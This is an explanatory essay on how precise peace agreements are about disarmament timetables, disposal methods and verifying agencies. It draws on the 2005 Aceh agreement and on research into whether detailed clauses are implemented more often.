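# How specific disarmament agreements must be about timetables, disposal methods and responsible agencies

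## What does a disarmament agreement have to settle?

A disarmament agreement is a written commitment to give up or limit weapons, and it can be either a peace agreement or an arms control treaty. Governments and armed groups sign peace agreements to end civil wars, and these mostly cover rifles, machine guns, mortars and explosives. States sign arms control treaties with one another, and these cover government arsenals kept in depots, such as nuclear missiles or chemical munitions. A rebel group that hands over its rifles may have no other means of protecting itself, whereas a state that scraps a class of missile still has an army. Muggah (2013), in *Negotiating Disarmament and Demobilisation*, quotes a former head of Colombia's M-19 guerrillas, who recalled the fear of a future without weapons as an "insurance policy".

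Agreements in both families vary widely in detail. Some give a date, a method and a named inspector, while others do little more than mention disarmament. It is unclear whether the detail helps, because an exact deadline can hold a reluctant party to its promise but also adds another commitment that a party can break.

After civil wars, disarmament is usually part of a package called disarmament, demobilization and reintegration (DDR). UNDDR's *Disarmament* (2020), the United Nations standard, defines disarmament as the collection, documentation, control and disposal of weapons held by fighters and often by civilians. Demobilization is the formal, controlled discharge of fighters from an army or armed group. Reintegration is the process by which they gain civilian status and find lasting work and income. Some armed groups reject the word disarmament because it suggests surrender, so negotiators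 write "decommissioning" or "putting weapons beyond use" instead. DDR clauses are often part of a comprehensive peace agreement, which Muggah defines as one that the major parties negotiated and that deals with the issues they fought over. An agreement can meet this definition and still fail to bring peace.

### The parts of a disarmament clause

Negotiators who want to be specific have five matters to settle:

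- Which items count, and how many. "All weapons" is a different promise from a number, and a number means little until somebody decides whether a home-made pistol counts towards it.
- When the handover starts and ends, and in what order the two sides act.
- What happens to the items afterwards. UNDDR keeps disposal apart from destruction. Disposal is removal from a stockpile by any method, and the standard lists six that armed forces traditionally use: sale, gift, use in training, dumping at sea, landfill, and destruction or demilitarization.
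- Who collects the items, and who checks that the collection took place.
- What follows if one side misses a step.

Small Arms Survey's *Talking about Disarmament* (2003) reprints disarmament clauses that vary widely in detail. The UN Security Council's 1994 mandate for Haiti covered disarmament in half a sentence, as one part of assuring public order. A year earlier, the Liberian factions that signed the Cotonou Agreement had accepted seven numbered paragraphs on disarmament. They were to give all their weapons to ECOMOG, a West African peacekeeping force, which would inventory them and lock them in armouries while UN observers verified the work. ECOMOG could also search for hidden weapons. The paragraphs did not specify any quantities or calendar dates.

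### Precision, obligation and delegation

Calling the Liberian clause "stronger" than the Haitian one would mix up several properties. In *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), the political scientists Abbott, Keohane and colleagues separated three, each a matter of degree. Precision means that the rules define unambiguously what conduct they require, authorize or forbid. Obligation means that the rules legally bind the parties. Delegation means that the parties have given someone else authority, for instance to check compliance or settle disputes.

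How precise a text is and whether it is legally binding are separate matters. If a government announces that it intends to scrap 200 launchers by 1 June, the announcement is exact, but nobody can hold the government to it in law. Article VI of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty legally binds the parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but it sets no date by which they must disarm.

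*The Concept of International Delegation* notes that high precision may indicate a low level of delegation. An outside body that must follow detailed instructions has little left to decide. Negotiators can also do the reverse, leaving a term open and giving someone the power to rule on it.

### A scale for comparing texts

Timing, disposal and agency (who does the work and who checks it) can each stand at one of three levels.

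| | Absent | Mentioned but open | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | No time given | "As soon as possible", "in phases" | Calendar dates, or a number of days from a known event |
| Disposal | Nothing on what follows collection | "Final disposition", with no method | A stated method, such as destruction or locked storage under a named guard |
| Agency | Nobody named | "International assistance", with no body or tasks | A named body with stated tasks |

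Each detail is graded on the signed text alone, and anything the parties work out later counts separately. A detail is fixed if two parties who distrust each other could not honestly disagree about what it requires. In the Cotonou paragraphs, the responsible agency is fixed and the timetable is absent. The disposal rule is harder to grade because the factions agreed to lock the fighters' weapons in storage without settling what would finally happen to them. The scale does not cover quantities or penalties, which need separate attention.

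### The Aceh agreement of 2005

The Free Aceh Movement (GAM) began an armed struggle in 1976 for the independence of Aceh, at the northern tip of Sumatra. Beeck, in *Re-paving the road to peace*, puts the death toll at 12,000 to 15,000. Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, mediated talks in 2005, and GAM and the Indonesian government signed a peace agreement in Helsinki on 15 August.

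In a single clause of the *Memorandum of Understanding* between the Government of Indonesia and the Free Aceh Movement (GAM), GAM undertook to decommission all arms, ammunition and explosives held by its participants and to hand over 840 arms. Monitors could count the 840 arms, but nobody had a list of GAM's weapons to check whether it had given up all of them.

The handover was to begin on 15 September 2005, proceed in four stages and end by 31 December. The government was to withdraw its "non-organic" forces (soldiers and police from outside the province) in four stages over the same dates. Each withdrawal would come immediately after monitors had verified the matching GAM stage, so a missed handover would delay the matching withdrawal. The text has no other penalty for lateness, though a GAM member who used a weapon after the signing would lose amnesty.

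The parties agreed that an Aceh Monitoring Mission from the European Union and contributing countries of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) would check compliance. They gave the monitors free movement throughout Aceh and gave up any veto over the mission's work. The head of mission could settle disputes with binding rulings, and the hardest cases would go to Ahtisaari, as chairman of the Crisis Management Initiative. Weapons were to be destroyed immediately after collection, with full documentation.

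That puts timing, disposal and agency at the fixed level. Delegation is also high. Obligation is harder to place, since the text is a memorandum and one signatory was not a state. But the parties did not set a quota for each stage, define a qualifying weapon or choose a method of destruction.

Muggah measures the disarmament provision at 0.29 of a page in a seven-page agreement. This figure probably excludes the lines on destruction and dispute settlement, which appear in later sections, but the total is short even with them. Bosnia's 1995 settlement devotes 0.94 of its 149 pages to disarmament. Word and page counts are a poor measure of how specific a provision is, so judging that requires reading the clause itself.

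### What GAM handed over

The two sides settled the missing details after signing, largely in a joint Commission on Security Arrangements chaired by the head of mission, Pieter Feith. According to Beeck, GAM had to deliver a quarter of the 840 weapons between the 10th and the 20th of each month, and the government then withdrew a quarter of its outside forces, usually by the end of that month. According to Schulze (2007), in *Mission Not So Impossible*, a weapon counted only if it had a steel barrel and a steel chamber and could fire lethal ordnance.

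GAM told the mission the general area of a handover two days ahead and the exact spot three hours ahead, which left time to set up generators for the saws. Monitors registered and photographed each weapon, cut it into three pieces and gave the scrap to the government.

| Stage (2005) | GAM handed over | Mission rejected | Mission accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 279 | 36 | 243 |
| October | 291 | 58 | 233 |
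| November | 286 | 64 | 222 |
| December | 162 | 20 | 142 |
| Total | 1,018 | 178 | 840 |

Beeck reproduces these figures from the mission. Peace Accords Matrix's *Disarmament*, a record of how the parties carried out the agreement, also lists 840 weapons accepted but puts the number handed over at 1,011.

The Indonesian government objected to some weapons that the monitors had accepted, including home-made grenade launchers, arguing that a standard firearm is factory-made. The World Bank's *Aceh Conflict Monitoring Update* for December 2005 lists 71 disputed weapons over the four stages. Beeck writes that Feith rejected 64 of the first 67, but her own count of 698 accepted weapons by November includes all 67. If the government's objections had prevailed, GAM would have finished at 769 and fallen short of its required number. The parties had not defined "arms", so the mission used its authority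 to decide which weapons counted.

The process nearly collapsed in November, when GAM replaced its representative on the decommissioning team and the new one announced that no weapons remained, although EU monitors had seen more. Schulze recounts that the previous peace process began to fail in February 2003, when GAM did not put its weapons beyond use. This time, intense negotiations brought GAM back to the process. It surrendered the last of the 840 weapons on 19 December, and Agence Europe (2005) reported that the EU foreign policy chief, Javier Solana, said the final withdrawals could now go ahead. GAM disbanded its armed wing on 27 December. The last outside police left on 5 January 2006, five days late.

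### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

The parties carried out the clause, or at least the part that could be counted. GAM handed over the required number of weapons twelve days before the deadline, and the monitors destroyed them. A study of specificity should measure this kind of implementation first.

Specifying an exact number of weapons made GAM's promise checkable, but did not ensure that the number was right. Beeck cites estimates of 3,000 to 5,000 GAM fighters, with a gun for about one in three, which would imply roughly 1,000 to 1,700 guns. GAM's leaders confirmed in writing on 20 December that no weapons remained under their command in Aceh, yet Beeck also writes that GAM never claimed to have handed in everything, and that the true figure is unknown. The United Nations' *Secretary-General welcomes withdrawal of Indonesian troops from Aceh* (2005) refers more carefully to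 a "declared arsenal" of 840 weapons.

The peace also held, at least over the period these sources cover. The World Bank used reports in two provincial newspapers to count clashes between GAM and government forces, and found 154 in 2005 before the signing, with 205 deaths. In the four and a half months afterwards, it counted 23 incidents and 4 deaths. The World Bank concedes that newspapers miss some incidents, but the drop is too large for that to explain. Beeck reports only three incidents between GAM and the army in 2006.

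The agreement's exact wording may not have produced these results. Schulze gives five reasons for the mission's success and puts the commitment of both parties first. GAM was also close to military defeat. A European Commission official told her that it would have been defeated in another two or three months, though the official expected the movement to come back. A party that close to defeat might have complied with a much less specific agreement.

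Other parts of the same agreement also give mixed evidence on whether detail helps. The reintegration provisions promised fighters land, work or social security without specifying amounts or dates, and Beeck blames this vagueness for substantial delays. But the exact figure of 3,000 fighters caused problems too. The government based the first reintegration payments on it, and GAM members told the World Bank that 3,000 was too few, so each fighter's share had to be split among 5 to 20 people. The signatories had also set a firm deadline of 31 March 2006 for a new law on Aceh's autonomy, but Indonesia's parliament argued over how much power to give the province and passed the law on 12 July, more than three months late.

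## How much detail do peace agreements contain, and why is so much left out?

The Aceh agreement specified how many weapons would be handed over, by what date, and who would verify it. Finding out how common such detail is requires reading hundreds of peace agreements. Researchers who have done this mostly recorded whether an agreement covers disarmament, and much less about how specific its terms are.

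### How often disarmament appears at all

For *Negotiating Disarmament and Demobilisation in Peace Processes*, Muggah and Rieger (2012) searched two databases. Over half of the 37 comprehensive peace agreements in the smaller one, all signed since 1989, had DDR provisions. In a 2013 review that draws on the same work, Muggah counts disarmament in 22 of the 37 (59%), demobilization in 20, and reintegration in 20.

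The figure of 22 may be slightly too high. Muggah names 22 countries whose agreements use DDR terms, then notes that three of them (Djibouti, the Philippines and South Africa) left disarmament out. If these are the same 22, the correct count is 19, still just over half.

The larger database holds 640 documents, including ceasefires, joint declarations and partial deals. Muggah found DDR terms in 66 of them, or about 10%. Muggah and Rieger's summary gives a figure below 5%, perhaps because only 31 documents (4.8%) came up under the label "DDR". Both figures rest on keyword searches, which miss many relevant provisions. A search for "disarmament" returned 12 agreements, and adding "weapons" and "ammunition" raised the total to 24. The searches found nothing from the former Yugoslavia, even though Muggah lists disarmament provisions for Bosnia, Croatia and Macedonia elsewhere in the same article.

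For a newer dataset from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), Palik, Rivera Celestino and colleagues recorded each component of DDR separately rather than treating it as a single yes-or-no item (*Disarmament, demobilization, and reintegration in peace agreements (1975–2021)*, 2025). They found at least one component in 47% of agreements and all three in 26.9%, so about a fifth of agreements had only one or two.

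The percentages differ partly because researchers disagree about what counts as a peace agreement. Badanjak, Wise and colleagues count more than 2,200 since 1990, across over 180 peace processes, in *Changing Peacemaking Practice*. Many of these only pause the fighting or set an agenda for talks, and their drafters had no reason to address disarmament. For parties trying to settle a whole war, the figure from the 37 comprehensive agreements is the better guide.

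### A page measure that does not measure length

Muggah also tried to measure how much space disarmament gets in peace agreements. His table scores 20 agreements for "prominence", which he describes as a fraction of one page. The highest score is 0.94, and he concludes that no agreement devotes more than about one page to disarmament.

He does not explain how he calculated the scores, but the other columns are enough to reproduce them. Dividing the page number where disarmament first appears by the total number of pages, then subtracting the result from 1, gives the published score in all 20 rows, five of which appear here.

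| Agreement | Total pages | Disarmament first appears on page | Muggah's score | 1 − (first page ÷ total pages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh 1997 | 11 | 11 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Indonesia (Aceh) 2005 | 7 | 5 | 0.29 | 0.286 |
| Cambodia 1991 | 57 | 38 | 0.33 | 0.333 |
| Croatia 1995 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| Bosnia 1995 | 149 | 9 | 0.94 | 0.940 |

The score measures how early disarmament first appears in an agreement, not how much the parties wrote about it. It can never reach 1, however long the provisions are, so the one-page ceiling is a product of the formula. Bangladesh scores zero only because disarmament first appears on the last page. The scores of 0.29 for Aceh and 0.94 for Bosnia, given earlier as lengths, are also positions, so they can't be used to compare how much the two agreements contain on disarmament.

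Disarmament provisions may still be short in general, as the Aceh clause is, but this table is not evidence of that. It also leaves out El Salvador, Guatemala and Mali, although all three are among Muggah's 22 countries. Omitting El Salvador makes agreements look vaguer than they are, because its peace accords are among the more elaborate. The government signed them in January 1992 with the Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front (FMLN), a left-wing guerrilla movement. Ong (2012), in *Managing Fighting Forces*, a handbook for mediators, describes "a complex timetable" in the accords, which tied the fighters' return to civilian life to reforms of state institutions.

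### What researchers have found about detail

*Costly Concessions* (Palik, 2025) comes closer to measuring content. Of 292 agreements signed between 1975 and 2021, 78 included all three components of DDR (disarmament, demobilization and reintegration). Palik coded each of these on 12 variables, grouped under inclusivity, robustness, precision and coercion. Among the 78, 62% gave third parties a role, 55% set up a national DDR commission, 11% mentioned women attached to armed groups and 25% mentioned minors.

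The figures for third parties and commissions cover only the responsible agencies, not how often the parties set a date or chose a disposal method. Even in this group of agreements, which covers the whole DDR package, nearly four in ten gave no role to an outside party, and 45% created no national commission. Negotiators can also create a commission without specifying its powers, so including one does not necessarily make an agreement detailed.

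Linke (2020), in *Provisions on SSR and DDR in Peace Agreements*, graded the detail of provisions on security sector reform (SSR), a subject related to disarmament. SSR covers changes to the police, army, courts and intelligence services. Linke studied 301 agreements from 2000 to 2015, all from wars over control of a central government. For the framework agreements, which settle the main political questions, Linke sorted provisions on police, defence and intelligence reform into general references, concrete mechanisms and detailed mechanisms. Only 13% of the police provisions were detailed, and 47% were general references. For defence reform, 22% were detailed and 31% were general references.

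Linke did not grade DDR in this way, and disarmament may follow a different pattern. DDR came up more often than police, justice or defence reform in ceasefire and implementation agreements, but less often in framework agreements. Linke infers that parties negotiate how to carry out DDR more often than how to carry out the other reforms. If that is right, a researcher who reads only the main political agreement may call a process vague even though the parties put the detail in another document.

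### Why negotiators leave details out

Marsh and Palik (2021) point out in *Negotiating Disarmament* that disarmament talks take place behind closed doors and have received little study. Most of what is known about negotiators' motives therefore comes from practitioners, who saw some processes closely but did not sample them systematically.

Agreements can leave out detail because the word "disarmament" is itself contentious. According to Muggah, it almost derailed the talks that led to the 2001 Bonn Agreement on Afghanistan, and the peace process in Nepal. The Bonn negotiators wrote instead that armed groups would "come under the command and control of the Interim Authority" and be reorganized. Nepal's Maoists preferred "management of arms and ammunition", as PRIO's *How Colombia’s Disarmament Process Transformed Weapons Into Symbols of Peace* recounts, and the FARC guerrillas in Colombia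 chose "dejación de armas", the laying down of arms. Ong explains that leaders have to persuade their own fighters to accept the deal, and those fighters may see disarmament as defeat.

An agreement can use a softer word than "disarm" and still make a specific promise. GAM agreed to "decommission" its weapons and accepted a figure of 840. The Bonn negotiators dropped the obligation to disarm along with the term, so an armed group could obey the sentence they agreed on without handing in any weapons.

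Parties also leave out details to keep their **bargaining power**. Small Arms Survey describes how the FMLN linked disarmament to land redistribution, which kept pressure on the government to deliver its reforms. A movement that has already agreed when and where to hand over its weapons has less to trade. Ong adds that a side gaining ground does not want to lose momentum by discussing disarmament, while a side that has just lost a battle wants time to regroup and rearm. There may be few moments when both sides want to write down the details.

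**Secrecy** makes it hard to agree on exact numbers. Camilla Waszink, a former arms adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, writes in Buchanan's collection *Reflections on Guns, Fighters and Armed Violence in Peace Processes* (2008) that a party may exaggerate its arsenal during the talks to look stronger, then understate it as the handover approaches to keep more weapons. Parties may also misstate how many fighters they have. Ong reports that most of Cambodia's factions probably overstated their forces by about two-thirds.

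In Aceh, GAM's count of its fighters may instead have been too low. Ong writes that GAM claimed 3,500 fighters during the talks but turned out to have 10,000. Beeck cites 3,000 to 5,000, so even years later there was no agreed figure. Some groups are too loosely organized to know their own strength. Others have a legal reason not to list their fighters, because the list can serve as evidence of crimes. The International Criminal Court had charged Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, with using child soldiers, among other crimes, when he told a UN official in 2006 that his force had no children in it, only combatants.

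**The order of the talks** also matters, though perhaps less than one would expect. Negotiators who reach a subject last may be tired and short of time, and Muggah complains that disarmament is too often left to the last minute. In El Salvador, disarmament was the last item on the agenda because the FMLN insisted on a full political agreement first, yet the parties still produced their complex timetable. Ong attributes this to the FMLN's military and political strength, which allowed it to refuse any disarmament that did not move in step with the government's reforms. The guerrillas wanted the detail because the dates bound the government too.

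Some gaps are unintended and result from a **lack of time and expertise**. Waszink notes that the senior politicians who lead peace talks may regard weapons as a technical matter and lack the knowledge to deal with them, which can lead to vague or unrealistic provisions. Bosnia's negotiators in 1995 set out arms control measures for heavy weapons but largely ignored small arms, although most recent wars have been fought mainly with small arms. According to Ong, parties who do not understand DDR fear conceding something by accident, so they either refuse to discuss it or take a hard line.

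Every extra detail also takes time to negotiate, and people may be dying in the meantime. But postponing the details can delay disarmament. Waszink argues that fighters and civilians may be unusually willing to give up weapons just after the fighting stops, and that this willingness can fade if the process stalls.

Negotiators can also fill gaps with text borrowed from other agreements. *Peace Agreements and Disarmament, Demobilization and Reintegration (DDR)* (Rusch, 2021) cites a senior UN mediation adviser who observed that DDR wording is often the same across agreements, whatever the context. Rusch, who worked on DDR for the UN in the Central African Republic and Libya, adds that parties sometimes sign under pressure, or because signing brings some advantage, without being sure what they have accepted or whether they will do it. An observer could therefore learn almost nothing about the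 signatories' intentions from such a clause, even if it is fairly precise.

### The case for constructive ambiguity

Some of these gaps are accidental, while others are constructive ambiguity, wording left open on purpose so that parties can sign even though they still disagree. Muggah says negotiators are often intentionally ambiguous about disarmament because they do not want to upset a carefully built process.

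Weapons matter to fighters for more than their military use. Palik and Marsh (2024), in *A theory of the symbolic role of disarmament during peace processes*, observe that all sides often negotiate the terms of disarmament intensely, even though it is rarely complete. They attribute this to its role as a symbol of the change from war to peace. If so, a dispute over a few thousand rifles could prevent an agreement on elections, land and the army, although the rifles would make little difference to the military balance. Leaving the disputed terms open would let the parties stop fighting and benefit from everything else they have agreed.

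Open wording may also lead parties to report their numbers more honestly later. Ong expects parties to hide some of their fighters and weapons during talks, as insurance against a collapse, and advises mediators to leave room in the agreement for them to declare these later. An exact total set when the two sides trust each other least may lock in a false declaration, because a party that later wanted to hand in more would have to admit that it had lied.

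Flexibility also helps when armed groups decide to disarm late. Small Arms Survey notes that agreements do not usually cover groups that stayed away from the talks. If such a group later wants to surrender its weapons, a peace mission with a strict mandate often has to turn it away.

Burundi's government took former rebels into an enlarged army and put off deciding who would stay. It planned to reduce the army gradually once it had worked out how to choose. Ong credits this approach with giving the fighters a stake in the peace and postponing decisions that might have been impossible at the time. But the state has to pay for a much larger force until it shrinks, and many fighters come to expect a military career that will not last.

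### The case against it

Waszink accepts that delay can help parties reach an agreement, but warns that it can quickly backfire, because a subject too difficult to settle during the talks is usually harder to settle afterwards without clear provisions. Her example is Liberia, where the factions' agreements of 1993 to 1996 did not say how to dispose of the weapons that peacekeepers collected. Charles Taylor, who had led one of the factions, became president a few months after the collection ended in 1997, and it took more than two years to persuade him to destroy the weapons.

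The Liberian case is weaker evidence against constructive ambiguity than it first appears, because Waszink presents the gap in the agreement as an oversight, not a tactic. It does show how the balance of power can shift after signing. A faction leader who needs an agreement may accept a requirement to destroy weapons, but if the agreement omits it, a president who already has what he wanted can refuse without breaking a promise.

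Vagueness can also conceal bad faith. Waszink suggests that progress on weapons is a useful sign of whether the parties intend to end the war. If one side will not discuss any number, date or inspector, the other side learns something about its intentions before taking a risk. Vague wording removes that test, because a party that plans to keep its arsenal can sign as easily as one that does not. Waszink recommends discussing weapons in as much detail as possible during the talks, and Small Arms Survey likewise wants detailed provisions in the agreement itself.

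Both Waszink and Ong see limits to how much detail an agreement should contain. Waszink expects the parties to renegotiate some points as new problems arise, and she warns that settling the issue on paper does not guarantee success. Ong's handbook asks the parties to agree on the number of fighters and weapons, the rules for accepting each, a timeline and the institutions that will do the work. But Ong also wants the timeline to be realistic, and reports riots and clashes where poorly drafted provisions contained promises that nobody could keep. An unrealistic 90-day deadline carries this risk whether the parties invented it or copied it from another country's agreement.

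Much of the disagreement is about who can settle what an agreement leaves open once it is in force. GAM and the Indonesian government did not define "arms", but they gave the head of the monitoring mission the power to rule on disputes, and he used it. The Liberian factions also left their text ambiguous, on disposal, but gave no one the power to order destruction. Ong describes another approach, in which the parties put the technical details in an implementation annex instead of the main political text. The annex sets out which fighters and weapons qualify and who will carry out the programme.

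Vague clauses are also hard to judge by their results because of the circumstances in which negotiators choose them. Muggah notes that disarmament terms may be more straightforward when a war has a clear victor, and that negotiations are likely to be more fraught when it ends in a costly stalemate. Vague clauses are therefore probably more common in the harder cases. If more of them fail, the reason may be the state of the war when the parties signed, and a fair comparison with detailed agreements has to account for that.

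## Are detailed agreements carried out more often?

Peace agreements that contain more safeguards tend to last longer. It is much less certain that precise wording makes the parties more likely to comply, because most studies record only whether an agreement has a clause on a subject, not how precise the clause is. Parties who intend to comply may also be more willing to write down the details, so detailed agreements could be carried out more often even if the detail had no effect.

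### Why clear terms might help

The usual argument for detail starts from the commitment problem, which is that a promise is hard to trust when the other side may gain by breaking it after you disarm. Walter (1999), in *Designing Transitions from Civil War*, used this problem to explain why wars resume even after the parties have settled their political differences. Of 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990, 17 led to formal negotiations. The parties reached settlements in 13 of these but carried out only eight.

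Disarmament weakens each side at a time when no government or police force can protect it. A group that has given up half its weapons is more exposed, so it reacts more strongly to any hint of cheating and becomes less likely to hand over the rest.

Clear terms could ease this fear by exposing a breach while it is still small. Under the schedule agreed by GAM and the Indonesian government for Aceh, GAM had to hand over 210 weapons a month. If it had delivered only 100 in September, the government would have known within days and could have held back one of its four troop withdrawals without abandoning the agreement. If the agreement had said only "as soon as possible", a commander who planned to keep his guns could have stalled for months without clearly breaking a promise, and the government could not have distinguished him from one delayed by a flooded road.

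Honest parties may need clear terms too. *Does flexibility promote the implementation of civil war cease-fire agreements?* (Park, 2023) describes a "managerial school", which includes the legal scholars Chayes and Chayes and treats signing as a strong sign that a party is likely to comply. If that is right, confusion may cause many of the breaches that do occur, and precise wording would prevent some of them by making clear what each party has to do.

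Walter doubts that a good timetable is enough. A surprise attack could destroy a disarmed group, so early warning of a breach offers little protection. Disarming in stages stops either side from gaining an advantage during the process, but weapons are easy to buy and hide, and an opponent who plans to cheat can wait until the last stage is over. Walter concludes that an outside party has to verify or enforce disarmament.

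One of Walter's eight successes also shows that specific terms do not have to be written down. The factions in Yemen's civil war of 1962 to 1970 agreed on a very specific political and military settlement but never put it in writing.

States that sign arms control treaties keep their armies and can respond if the other side cheats. Early warning of cheating, and the precise terms that make it possible, should therefore be more useful to them than to disarmed rebels.

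Some scholars of international law and economics prefer flexible agreements, arguing that governments cooperate more readily when they can temporarily relax a commitment in difficult circumstances. Park replies that this assumes the parties will keep dealing with each other, whereas a group that has given up its weapons may not survive a single violation. If the parties can renegotiate the terms in a few months, a commander may also prefer to keep his weapons until then, or to resume fighting to improve his bargaining position.

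### Ceasefires between states

Fortna (2003), in *Scraps of Paper?*, tested whether the content of an agreement affects how long peace lasts. According to *Peace Agreement Provisions and the Durability of Peace* (Kane 2019), a review of statistical research for mediators, the sample was 48 ceasefires in interstate wars that ended from 1946 to 1997. Fortna used hazard analysis, which estimates what raises or lowers the risk that war will resume. The analysis controlled for conditions that make peace easier or harder, including how decisive the victory was, the losses from the war and the two sides' relative strength.

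Peace lasted longer after stronger agreements. Demilitarized zones, explicit third-party guarantees, peacekeeping and joint commissions for settling disputes all helped. Kane notes that Fortna found no similar effect for arms control provisions or for withdrawing forces from the ceasefire line.

The result on arms control fits poorly with the view that detailed promises about weapons keep the peace. Limits on weapons may matter less to two states than the distance between their armies. But the test only checked whether an agreement had an arms control provision, which can be anything from a general promise to an exact ceiling, so it cannot show which kind works.

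In Kane's account of this research, a "stronger" agreement is one that contains more of these mechanisms. An agreement could therefore count as strong because it has a peacekeeping force and a commission, even if the parties left the duties of both unclear. The result for demilitarized zones is better evidence that precision helps, since a zone needs a boundary that both armies can find. However, Fortna studied whether peace lasted, and two states can stay at peace without carrying out everything they signed.

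### Agreements after civil wars

Several studies of civil wars count how many subjects an agreement covers. Kane describes how Joshi and Quinn checked 196 agreements from 1975 to 2011 for 27 types of provision. The more types an agreement contained, the less likely it was to end in renewed violence or need a follow-up agreement. Joshi and Quinn argue that reforms in many areas act as insurance, because the failure of one does less damage to the whole. Their argument supports breadth rather than detail, since an agreement can cover all 27 subjects vaguely.

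Research on disarmament clauses often tests whether an agreement includes a programme, but not how detailed it is. Kane cites two such studies, by Matanock and by Keels, in which peace lasted longer when the agreement included a DDR programme. In both, a one-line promise to disarm could count the same as a full schedule.

Mattes and Savun came closer to measuring specificity in a study of 51 civil war ceasefires, which Kane also summarizes. War was less likely to resume where third parties monitored the agreement, particularly if both sides had to report their military strength and the monitors could verify the reports. A party that reports its strength has committed itself to a figure, even if the figure was not in the original agreement. But these provisions combine a figure with outside monitoring, and the monitoring may account for most of the benefit.

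All of these studies measure whether war resumed. The Peace Accords Matrix, a project at the University of Notre Dame, records whether parties kept their promises. *Annualized Implementation Data on Comprehensive Intrastate Peace Accords, 1989–2012* (Joshi, Quinn and Regan, 2015) introduced its data, which cover 51 types of provision in 34 comprehensive agreements for up to ten years after signing.

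Coders score each provision every year from 0 (no implementation) to 3 (full implementation). An agreement's overall score is its total as a percentage of the maximum. *Network Perspective on the Efficiency of Peace Accords Implementation*, by Dambanemuya, Joshi and Horvát, reports that Mali's National Pact earned 40 of a possible 48 points, or 83%, and that the average provision reached about 75% within a decade.

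One of the 51 provisions is a "detailed implementation timeline". Researchers could use this as a direct, if crude, measure of specificity and compare agreements that have such a timeline with those that do not. However, a timeline for the whole agreement may be precise about elections but vague about weapons.

Dambanemuya and colleagues divided the 34 agreements by how fully the parties had implemented them. The nine least implemented had 17.7 provisions on average, the middle sixteen had 23.4, and the nine most implemented had 21.2. Implementation therefore did not rise steadily with the number of subjects covered. With only nine agreements at each end, a difference of two or three provisions could easily be chance.

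The differences between subjects are larger. Provisions for a UN transitional authority, peacekeepers, international arbitration and independence referendums were fully implemented wherever they appeared. Media reform, reparations and the management of natural resources scored 50% or less. Outsiders carry out much of the work in the first group, while the second depends on a government continuing to pay for reforms or give up control. An agreement's average score may therefore depend more on what the parties promised than on how precisely they worded it.

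In the Matrix data, agreements that include transitional power-sharing, dispute resolution and verification have also been carried out more fully. Verification works best with a clear standard to check against, but a dispute commission may be most useful where the text is vague. The finding therefore supports including these procedures, but it doesn't show that the rest of the agreement has to be precise.

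If detail does improve implementation, it may also help to keep the peace. Kane cites a separate study by Joshi and Quinn in which peace lasted longer where the parties had implemented more of their agreement. Peace may also improve implementation, though, since a government is more likely to keep funding a reintegration programme if its former enemies have not returned to fighting.

#### Exact promises are easier to break

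Implementation scores may also understate how well detailed agreements are carried out. In Aceh, the last outside police left five days after the deadline. A strict coder could mark that as a failure, but the same departure would have counted as full compliance if the parties had written "as soon as possible". Similarly, handing over 800 weapons falls short of a promise to hand over 840, while almost any reduction can satisfy a promise to "reduce armed forces".

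Detailed agreements could therefore produce more disarmament and still receive lower scores. Researchers can avoid this problem by also using a measure that does not depend on the agreement's wording, such as the share of a group's estimated weapons that it gave up within a year. Weapons estimates are poor for most armed groups, as the dispute over GAM's numbers shows, but their errors do not come from the wording.

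#### Five disarmament programmes compared

*Disarmament and demobilisation in comparative perspective*, published by NOREF, a Norwegian centre that supports peace processes, used the Matrix to compare disarmament in Nepal (2006), Liberia (2003), Macedonia (2001), Aceh (2005) and South Sudan (2005). It linked a definite timeline to timely disarmament, especially where the parties largely finished before the first elections. It also found that outside bodies with a strong mandate solved problems faster.

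Economic benefits tied to cantonment, the housing of fighters in camps before their discharge, could prolong a programme, perhaps because they gave fighters a reason to stay. An exact deadline will not achieve much if the same agreement gives fighters a financial reason to miss it.

These findings support the case for detail more directly than the large statistical studies do, because they concern the speed of disarmament. But five cases are too few to separate the effect of a timeline from the other differences between them. Aceh had a fixed timeline, a strong monitoring mission and a rebel movement close to defeat, and any of these might explain why disarmament there finished on time. NOREF also chose cases where disarmament had gone ahead, so the comparison cannot show whether a timeline helps a programme to start.

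#### Ceasefires with open terms

Park studied the opposite of a fixed text, using 50 civil war ceasefires from 1989 to 2008. Each received one point for every feature that made it more flexible:

- a clause that let the parties amend the terms on a specific issue (9 ceasefires)
- a clause that let them amend the agreement as a whole (13)
- planned talks on matters already in the agreement (18)
- planned negotiations on new issues (23)
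- no statement that the agreement was binding (41)

Park then measured how long each ceasefire lasted before the signatories' forces took part in confirmed violence. Eight broke down on the day they took effect. Ceasefires with higher flexibility scores were more likely to break down, even after Park controlled for factors such as the number of signatories, the level of democracy and the presence of armed groups that had not signed. Clauses on third-party enforcement seemed to help, but the effect disappeared once Park controlled for flexibility.

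The score measures vagueness only loosely. Of the 104 points across the 50 ceasefires, 41 come from the absence of a binding statement, which concerns obligation rather than precision. Only the planned talks on existing matters clearly indicate unfinished terms, and those terms may soon be settled. In Park's example, the government of El Salvador and the FMLN agreed to meet on 5 January 1992 to negotiate their timetable, and they signed their elaborate accords later that month.

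Other researchers count some of the same features as strengths. Kane describes an index by Badran in which a procedure for renegotiating the agreement adds to its quality, and agreements with higher scores were less likely to lead to renewed conflict. The index combines 18 types of provision, so this result does not show that renegotiation clauses help on their own. Still, a procedure for changing the terms could easily have the opposite effect from a lack of clear terms.

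### Do willing parties simply write more detail?

Park warns that the result does not prove cause and effect. Parties that sign half-heartedly may leave terms open and then break the agreement, even if the open terms themselves do no harm. The same problem affects any comparison between detailed and vague agreements.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 50 agreements are between willing parties, who write a detailed text 80% of the time and carry out 80% of their agreements, detailed or not. Another 50 are between reluctant parties, who write a detailed text 30% of the time and carry out only 20% of their agreements, detailed or not.

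| Parties | Detailed agreements | Of these, carried out | Vague agreements | Of these, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | 40 | 32 (80%) | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Reluctant | 15 | 3 (20%) | 35 | 7 (20%) |
| All | 55 | 35 (64%) | 45 | 15 (33%) |

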